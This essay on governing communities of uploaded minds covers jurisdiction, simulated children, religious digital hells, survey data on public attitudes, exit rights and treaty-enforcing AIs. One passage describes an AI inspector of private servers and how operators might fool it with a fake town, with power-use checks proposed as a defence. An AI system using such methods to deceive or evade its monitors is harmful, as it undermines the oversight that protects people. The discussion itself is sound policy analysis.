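Countries that agreed about what an upload is could still disagree about whose laws apply to one. Suppose the town's server is in Iceland, the operator is a Delaware company, Ana was a Spanish citizen and her sister lives in Chile. The community forbids calls on its day of rest. Ana's dying sister asks to speak to her on that day. Ana wants to take the call, but the town council refuses to allow it.

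A Chilean court could order the operator to connect them, but would struggle to enforce the order unless the company had property in Chile. A Delaware court could enforce such an order, but it might decide that Ana had accepted the day of rest in her contract. If Spain still considered Ana a citizen, it might claim a duty to help her as it would any citizen abroad. Iceland could send police to the building. The other residents could reasonably object that they are the ones who keep the day of rest, and that none of these governments consulted them.

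Iceland could cut off the electricity, but that would stop everyone in the town. The United States, as the company's home country, could give much more precise orders, and its law already lets it demand data held abroad. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft had stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they keep it. If judges treated uploads as data, an American court could order the company to hand them over wherever it ran the town.

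Orders from different courts could also conflict. One court might order the operator to delete an upload because a technician had scanned her without consent, while another might order it to preserve her as the only witness to the crime. The operator would have to disobey one court, probably the one with less power to punish it.

Operators might look for lenient hosts, as shipowners register their ships in countries with light regulation. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to dominate the production of digital minds in the first decade. The survey asked about machine-learning systems, but uploads would need similar data centres. Some respondents also mentioned the oceans, outer space and outsourcing. A ship on the high seas is still generally subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and under the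 Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it.

All these courts would be too slow for some residents. If a judge took a week to grant an emergency order, a resident living at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as over 19 years. Her sister's call would still be waiting, because the sister lives at ordinary speed. But in a quarrel between two fast residents, the operator would usually have settled the matter long before any judge heard of it.

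### Children who know nothing else

A religious community with its own server could create new members as well as admit the dead. It might raise a simulated infant in the town, or design an adult who believed the doctrine from her first moment. Either one might know of no other way to live and think the town was the whole world.

The community would claim the ordinary rights of parents. Every family passes on beliefs before a child can judge them, and nobody can offer a neutral upbringing instead. Governments that took minority children from their families to improve them have often done terrible harm, as Canada did with its residential schools for Indigenous children. Outsiders would appeal to the child's right to an open future, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg called it in 1980. Adults violate this right if they close off choices the child would be entitled to make once she grew up.

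The US Supreme Court weighed similar claims in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Amish parents had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, at about age 14, and the court sided with the parents. One of its reasons was that Amish children learned to work hard and rely on themselves, so they could probably support themselves even if they left the community. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have found out what all the children wanted, since their futures were at stake.

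A child born in the town would be much worse placed than an Amish teenager, who can see cars go by and walk to a neighbour's house. The town's software controls everything this child sees. If she did find out about the world outside, she would need somebody to move her file and pay for her hardware. The court's assurance that a child who left could manage would apply to her only if the community had taught her about the outside world and someone had kept a place for her there.

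The designed adult is a harder case. Her makers could say they had closed off no options for her, because a version of her without the faith would have been someone else, and she is glad to exist. That is a good answer to the complaint that they made her worse off. But it doesn't excuse them if they also removed her ability to doubt, because then no evidence or experience could lead her to reconsider.

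Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents suggested that digital minds might inherit entrenched beliefs from earlier generations of models, including the belief that they themselves have no moral standing. A community that thought software had no soul could produce digital residents who sincerely believed that nobody could wrong them. Visitors would then hear no complaints, however badly the community treated these residents.

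Outsiders would also have practical reasons to care. Some of the children would eventually leave and need homes. Those who stayed might claim votes in outside elections, where a large group of copies could decide the result. The community would depend on outsiders for electricity and spare parts, and could not stop them from sheltering a child who got out.

### A hell for members only

A religious community that built a heaven might decide that it needed a hell too. Its leaders could argue that members had agreed to this. A man might sign a statement at 30 accepting that if he committed a grave sin and didn't repent, the community would punish him after death for as long as its doctrine required. The leaders could also argue that many religions already teach that hell exists, and that they would only be running one for people who believed in it.

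Consent is a weak justification for a hell that people can never leave. Monks accept harsh discipline, but they are free to go. After a century of pain, the man in hell might barely remember signing anything. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include selling oneself into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Consent to an irrevocable hell has the same flaw, and the members' children would not have consented at all.

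Outsiders could not treat such a hell as the faith's private business. The faith might still have a backup of a woman who had left it and moved abroad, and its leaders could run that backup in hell while she was still alive. Her new country would then have to decide whether it owed protection to the backup as well as to her. If it decided to protect the backup, the faith could not ignore that decision, because the country might block the sale of computer parts to the faith or try to shut the hell down by force.

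### The war in *Surface Detail*

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) depicts a conflict like this. Many civilisations in the book can record people's minds and run them after death, and some use this technology to build Hells, where the dead suffer the tortures their religions promised.

The defenders of the Hells say that people behave better if they expect punishment after death. Some of the living go through a Hell for a while and come back to frighten the rest. The defenders also value their traditions and resent foreigners who tell them how to run their afterlives. Opponents think that torturing conscious beings is barbaric, whatever they did when they were alive. They won't defer to each society's customs, because the victims can't leave or make themselves heard. Two academics, Prin and Chay, enter their own people's Hell to bring back testimony, but only Prin gets out.

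The two sides agree to fight a war entirely inside simulations and to accept the result. Soldiers who die in one battle can wake up for the next, so the fighting should cause no real deaths. The Culture opposes the Hells but officially stays out of the war. When the anti-Hell side begins to lose, it tries to cheat by hacking, and then takes the war into the physical world, where the computers that run the Hells are open to attack. Many of these are on the estate of Joiler Veppers, a businessman who hosts them for other civilisations and arranges their destruction when it suits him.

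The anti-Hell side breaks the agreement for a reason that is easy to state. If it cares only about reducing harm, it will attack when

p × S > W

Here p is the chance that a physical attack succeeds, S is the suffering that success would prevent, and W is the harm the attack would cause, including the damage from broken promises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Hells hold a billion people who each face 1,000 more years of torture, and that an attack has a one-in-ten chance of success. On average, it would prevent 100 billion years of torture. A side that believed this would attack even if it expected an appalling war.

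A supporter of the Hells could reason similarly if she thought that closing them would corrupt her whole society. Each side had a strong reason to keep the agreement only while it expected to win. Losing an election is easier to accept, partly because the losers can try again in a few years and seldom think their defeat has condemned anyone to torture in the meantime.

One criticism of the novel is that Banks rigs the moral argument. His Hells are lurid, and Veppers, who profits from them, is a murderer, so readers are unlikely to side with the people who want to keep the Hells. The treaty-breakers also succeed, which makes them easier to forgive. The criticism seems fair. A harder test would be a mild, temporary punishment that someone requested. Suppose a man who killed a child while driving drunk asks to spend a year alone in a bare room before he joins his family in the town, and he can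 stop whenever he likes. The horrors of Banks's Hells give us hardly any reason to forbid that.

The argument from deterrence also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on Banks. A Hell can deter only the living, and it deters them because they believe in it, so a convincing film of people in agony would work about as well as real agony, at least until someone exposed the trick. Anyone who insists on real suffering has to say that sinners deserve it. But punishment should end once sinners have suffered as much as they deserve, so an everlasting Hell would be defensible only if some sins deserved endless pain.

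### How divided people might be

Caviola and Saad also asked their experts about public opinion and politics ten years after the first digital mind, again assuming that mind is a machine-learning system. About 50 of the 67 answered.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| What share of citizens will believe that digital minds exist? | 60% |
| What share will want them to have basic protection from harm? | 50% |
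| What share will want them to have civil rights too, such as self-ownership? | 30% |
| How likely is it that their rights will be among the five most contentious issues in US politics? | 37.5% |
| How likely is it that at least 10,000 of them will persistently claim civil rights? | 70% |

If these forecasts are right, there could be two separate arguments. The public would be evenly split over whether anyone may hurt a digital mind, and most people would oppose letting one own itself. But the experts disagreed widely. On the question about US politics, the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Their own interest in digital minds may also have led them to overestimate how much everyone else would care.

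Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report results from the 2021 and 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys of the American public, which had 3,500 respondents in total. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% said yes, 24% said no and 38% were unsure. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it.

Someone can consistently want nobody to create such minds and want the law to protect any that exist. In the 2021 wave, 76% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from retaliatory punishment, and 82% wanted them protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. If a religion opened a digital hell, most Americans would probably oppose it, provided they believed that the people inside could feel. The survey has continued, and the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* sampled 1,099 adults from one panel and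 1,510 from another.

These answers may not reflect attitudes towards uploads. The survey's definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains, but most respondents were probably picturing a robot or a chatbot. When asked about different kinds of AI separately, respondents showed the most moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains, averaging 3.43 on a five-point scale. The public might therefore have more sympathy for uploads than the general figures suggest.

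*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five experiments that come closer to Ana's situation. In total, 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved just like humans. On average, they thought even the most advanced systems were about as conscious as an ant, far below a chimpanzee. But many participants gave those systems very low scores, and others gave them very high ones.

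Ratings rose when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and when experts said it was conscious. They rose most when it had gradually changed from a human into an AI while keeping its memories. The same neighbours might therefore accept a man whose doctors had gradually replaced his brain with chips, but doubt that Ana, whose brain was scanned after she died, felt anything.

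## Arrangements that might settle these disputes

People who disagree this much about what uploads are will probably never agree on how uploads should live. Philosophers have proposed several arrangements that might still prevent conflict, and two cases show how these arrangements differ. In one, Ana's town bans residents from leaving. Ana votes for the ban because she is tired of losing friends, and she signs a promise to stay. Nobody has edited her mind or threatened her. Ten years later she changes her mind and asks to go. In the other, a community wants to run a hell for members who volunteer to suffer for their sins, and it asks its neighbours not to interfere.

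### Many towns and a right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single community could be ideal for everyone. He listed many people, including Elizabeth Taylor, to show how much individuals differ, according to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). He proposed a "framework for utopia", in which people start and join whatever communities they like, under a minimal state that only protects their rights. Under this framework, Ana's town could keep its day of rest while the town next door ran a casino.

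Nozick treats stability as the mark of a good community. *The framework for utopia*, by Bader, explains that a community is stable if no member can think of another lasting community that they would rather join. Nozick developed the idea with a thought experiment in which people create worlds by imagining them. He had to forbid them to imagine inhabitants who automatically love the world they are in, because any world could then pass the test. The operator of a digital heaven could make its residents love it by editing them. Bader adds that people may also stay because moving is too difficult or because they are forced to, so stability is good evidence of a good community only when members can leave easily and freely.

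Nozick called people "imperialists" if they would force their ideal on others. His framework lets them live by their own rules but not impose them on their neighbours. Bader defends this by arguing that everyone's wishes about their own community could in principle be satisfied together, while their wishes about other people's communities could not. This argument works well against a religious group that wants to ban copying in every town, but less well against people who want to close a neighbour's hell, because they may be speaking for inmates who want to get out.

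The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give communities even more freedom. *Living According to Conscience*, by Baccarini and Perhat, describes his picture of society as an archipelago, where each community is sovereign on its own island. In his 2001 essay *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas compares two versions of a free society. In the Federation of Liberty, communities leave one another alone, even if some of them hold members captive. Outsiders may broadcast to the captives and shelter anyone who escapes. In the Union of Liberty, a central court intervenes wherever people have lost freedoms they never agreed to give up. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court, so he prefers the Federation, though he admits it could contain very little liberty.

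His worry about the court is realistic, but the Federation relies on people being able to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, Kukathas thinks people are free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains them. Human beings can leave if others don't interfere, but Ana's upload can't go anywhere unless somebody sends her file.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, had already argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave may be useless in practice. A woman with little schooling and no money, who has learned since childhood that her place is at home, may be unable to leave even though the law allows it. Okin also wanted women to have a real say within their communities, so that they didn't have to choose between obeying and leaving. Ana might likewise prefer another vote on the ban to leaving,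 since most of her friends are in the town.

Kukathas doubts that everyone needs to be able to question their way of life. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, describes Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little of the wider world but has his family, his skills and his religion. The fisherman may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. This is a fair reason not to make residents sit through lectures about other towns, but it doesn't justify hiding those towns from a resident who asks.

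### What an upload needs in order to leave

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist William Galston thinks a meaningful right to leave has four conditions. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. An upload would also have some more practical needs.

| Need | What it means for Ana's upload | How a town could withhold it |
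|---|---|---|
| A readable file | A complete copy of her in a format other operators can run | Use a secret format or leave out memories |
| Somewhere to run | A town that has to accept her | Agree with other towns to turn leavers away |
| Money | Enough for the move and her first year | Keep her endowment or charge a huge exit fee |
| Knowledge | News of other towns and a private line to them | Block the messages or fake them |
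| A mind free to decide | No edits that remove the wish to leave | Edit her before she asks |

If the town sends Ana's file by copying it and keeps the original running, the copy will be free, but the original will still be in a town she wants to leave. To prevent this, the town would have to stop the original at the moment of transfer and give up its backups of her. A resident who thought a copy wouldn't be her could ask the town to ship the machine she runs on instead.

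Money matters more to an upload than to most people who leave a community, because an upload with no money would stop running. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men whose Hutterite colony had expelled them sued for a share of its common property. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, but the men could at least look for work the next day.

A shared fund could prevent this fairly cheaply. If a group of towns had a million residents, 1% of them left each year, and each leaver needed $1,000 for her first year, the fund would cost $10 million a year, or $10 per resident. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports Kukathas's general objection that taxes for protecting such a framework might kill off communities that produce no significant surplus. But $10 seems bearable for a resident who already costs $1,000 a year. The bill would rise if many leavers couldn't support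 themselves after the first year.

Ana would also need somewhere to go. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how private associations could create something like apartheid by shunning a family and then anyone who refused to join in, even though each member did only what an individual is free to do. Towns could trap Ana the same way if each refused to admit her, so at least one would need a duty to admit anyone.

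Even with these arrangements, someone has to decide whether Ana's promise to stay is binding. Nozick would presumably hold her to it, because he thought a free society should let people sell themselves into slavery, a view that LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* discusses. In *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, Ellerman recalls publishing a mock defence of such contracts under a pseudonym to make liberals face the argument that some rights can't be signed away.

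Kukathas gives a better answer than Nozick's in a footnote. He says that people who sell themselves into slavery keep the right to break the contract but must compensate the other party. Ana could therefore leave and pay for whatever her departure costs the town. The compensation would need a limit, because a demand for 1,000 years' wages would effectively prevent her from leaving. A few months' notice would probably give the town most of what it wanted from the ban.

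A simulated hell for volunteers is easy to allow if the inmates can leave, but Kukathas's Federation would tolerate it even if they couldn't. Captives there may appoint outsiders to rescue them, but outsiders have no right to search a place on suspicion alone. An upload trapped in a simulated furnace with no way to contact outsiders can't appoint anyone. For uploads, the right to leave therefore needs support from rules that apply inside every town.

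### A minimum inside every town

Nozick himself later described ethics as having several layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought a society should enforce only the first layer, an "ethics of respect" made up of rights against interference. For uploads, the enforceable minimum might be:

- Nobody may keep a resident in a town after she asks to leave.
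- Nobody may keep her in pain after she asks for it to stop.
- Nobody may delete, copy or edit her without her consent.
- She can speak privately to an advocate outside the town.

Believers would need a reason to accept such a list. Rawls hoped that people with incompatible religions could support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic could support Ana's right to leave by citing the Second Vatican Council, which declared in 1965 that nobody should be forced to act against their conscience in religious matters. A Muslim could cite the Qur'an's statement that there is no compulsion in religion, and an atheist could say that captivity makes people miserable. A right to be deleted on request is missing from the list because Catholics who regard deletion as killing would probably refuse to sign.

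Some believers would reject even this short list. Suppose a preacher is certain that anyone who leaves the town will suffer for ever. To him, letting Ana go is like letting a child run into traffic. Rawls would call him unreasonable for wanting to force his doctrine on people who can reasonably reject it, and Rawls may be right, but that won't persuade the preacher.

It might work better to point out that his followers are a minority nearly everywhere else, where the same list stops operators from editing them to make them atheists. This gives him a reason to sign, though perhaps only until he expects to win, which is why Rawls distinguished such a truce from a real consensus. Agreeing early could help. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival partisans, each sure of being right, could agree on a fair way to settle factual disputes before anyone knows whom it will favour. Towns could also agree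 on rights before religious groups know whether they will end up strong or weak.

There is also a good case for keeping the list short. Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist, takes Okin to mean that minorities should generally reform themselves before they receive group rights, and he calls this "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". His example is Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination. Outsiders could misread a voluntary penance just as badly, so they should ask the person doing it.

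Under the minimum, Ana can leave despite her promise. She loses the power to bind herself permanently, which she may have valued, but she could still agree to a notice period.

The community can have its hell as long as each volunteer can stop. A volunteer in agony may be unable or too ashamed to ask, so the operator could switch off the pain for an hour a day while an outside advocate asks whether he wants to continue. Believers might object, correctly, that a hell with a way out is only a penance, and so the minimum denies them what they wanted. But if a volunteer begs to stop on day 400, he is the one in pain, and his earlier consent does not relieve it.

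### An inspector that forgets

Nobody can enforce these rights without seeing what happens on private servers. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like child protection services, and they propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a server, report whether any crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it worked.

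This would be much better than using a human inspector, who would remember Ana's prayers. Some residents would still object that the reading itself violates their privacy. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy just by working out that person's inner thoughts.

The reports could also reveal more than they seem to. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information, but twenty answers can distinguish between 2²⁰ people, or just over a million. A government that could ask the inspector any twenty questions could identify one dissident in a town of a million. The questions would therefore have to be few, public and the same for every town. Even then, whoever controlled the list could add questions about blasphemy or disloyalty, so the inspector would be extremely useful to a powerful group that captured Kukathas's central court.

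False reports would be common too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 servers hide abuse, and the inspector judges any server correctly 99% of the time. It would report about 10 guilty servers and 100 innocent ones, so only about one report in eleven would be right. Nobody could question the inspector afterward, because it would have forgotten what it saw. The inspector could instead leave an encrypted record of each suspected crime, which a judge and the resident's advocate could open only together. Residents of the reported servers would lose some privacy, but that seems worth it.

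A dishonest operator might show the inspector a fake town and hide the real one. Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography could make some things easier to conceal. But a hidden upload can suffer only while a computer is running her, which uses electricity, so inspectors could compare a town's power use with the number and speed of the residents it declares.

In the two cases, an inspector could confirm that Ana had asked to leave and that the town had refused. The inspector could also check that the volunteers' stop signal worked and that nobody had edited their minds to make them volunteer. But the inspector couldn't settle whether a town may ban departure or run a hell, so the towns would still have to agree on that.

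### Bargains between towns

Towns with different values might agree to more if each got something it cared about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this moral trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In their example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie's agreement to stop dropping litter, and both think the world is better as a result.

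People with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians filled the other reachable galaxies with as much well-being as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The 99.99% split between digital minds and humans is a similar bargain.

Groups can also share resources by making what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls 50 of 100 units of hardware. If they act separately, each gets 50 units' worth of what it values. If they instead use all the hardware to run people who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these people 90% as good as those it would have made alone, each gets 90 units' worth.

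Ana's community could gain from trade because it forbids copying and so needs little hardware. It could give up its claim to new servers in exchange for its neighbours' promise never to copy its members. Trade between rival religions is harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who value worship but follow different deities, and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Each could gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with each other. By the same reasoning, Ana's community may find it easier to bargain with atheists than with another church.

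Towns may also fail to pay for something they all want. Suppose closing a cruel server would cost 100 units, and each of 50 towns would pay up to 4. No town would close it alone, although together they would pay up to 200. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that coordinating on such projects could greatly affect how well the future goes, and tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely so that there is more to gain from coordination.

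Bargaining also rewards threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Even if Bob gives in, he may think the world would be better without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on views that give extra weight to bad things, the harm could outweigh most of the good in the future if people carried out even a small share of such threats. They aren't sure that a legal system for preventing threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

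A community could use its proposed hell in this way, by demanding payment not to build it. One test is whether it would build the hell if nobody else cared. If it would, its neighbours can reasonably offer hardware in return for milder punishments, but they should refuse if the community only wants the hardware. In practice, extortionists would claim to be devout, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart.

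Another town could similarly buy Ana's release. That would help her, but it would also show her town that it can profit from holding people. And an inmate with nothing to offer would get nothing from a bargain unless somebody outside cared about him. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Towns should therefore trade in hardware and customs, but not in the minimum rights.

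### Treaties that enforce themselves

Towns will make fewer bargains if they expect each other to cheat. Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots, AIs built to enforce an agreement, could help. They could enforce terms that depend on judgement and would be hard to write into an ordinary contract, such as a promise to keep punishments humane. Many of these jobs would require an AI at least as capable as a human. Suppose the volunteers' community promises to let inmates stop, and its neighbours promise not to cut off its electricity. A treaty bot that controlled the power supply and could see into the hell could enforce both promises. It would be less help in getting the two sides to agree.

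Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that such arrangements could last almost indefinitely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors read the rules differently. A digital mind that understands what the founders wanted could be stored exactly, with many copies to correct errors in any one. If a working copy began to drift from the founders' aims, others could replace it with a fresh one. If no outside rival could overthrow them, institutions made of such minds could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

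The argument concerns technical feasibility, and it assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue for the importance of this century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest parts of his case and admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Scepticism about lock-in lasting billions of years seems reasonable, but even a century of it would be terrible for a mistreated upload running at 1,000 times human speed, who would experience it as 100,000 years.

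A treaty bot could protect Ana's right to leave better than any court, because no later majority could vote the right away. But it could also enforce the ban on departure for a million years, however often she begged to leave. Similarly, it could guarantee that the volunteers' stop signal always worked, or permanently block it.

### Expiry dates and review

A constitution that nobody can change protects minorities from later majorities, but it also preserves the founders' mistakes. Suppose the founders wrote a serious injustice into the rules, and each review of those rules has a 50% chance of correcting it and a 1% chance of letting a majority strip a minority of its rights.

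| Reviews | Average life of the injustice | Chance that the minority keeps its rights for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | As long as the constitution lasts | 100% |
| Every 100 years | 200 years | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |
| Every 10 years | 20 years | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |

Judging by these invented numbers, towns probably shouldn't review every rule on the same schedule. Protections should continue unless the people they protect agree to a change. If a minority's protection lapsed unless everyone renewed it, a hostile majority would only have to wait. Restrictions should expire, so that the people who want them have to argue for them again. For example, Ana's promise to stay could lapse every year unless she renewed it, and a volunteer's punishment could lapse every day.

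Review and expiry dates are harder to set when uploaded minds run faster than humans. If a resident living at 1,000 times human speed got a review every 100 years of her own time, people outside would face one about every five weeks. Restrictions on one person should probably expire according to the time she experiences, and treaties between towns according to calendar time.

If a town designed all its residents to approve of its constitution, they would renew it at every review, even if it was a mistake, because none of them would want to change it. Some of the reviewers should therefore come from outside the town and have the power to question residents privately and compare them with versions saved before anyone edited them. A treaty bot could ensure that these reviews took place on time, even if the town's rulers wanted to cancel them.
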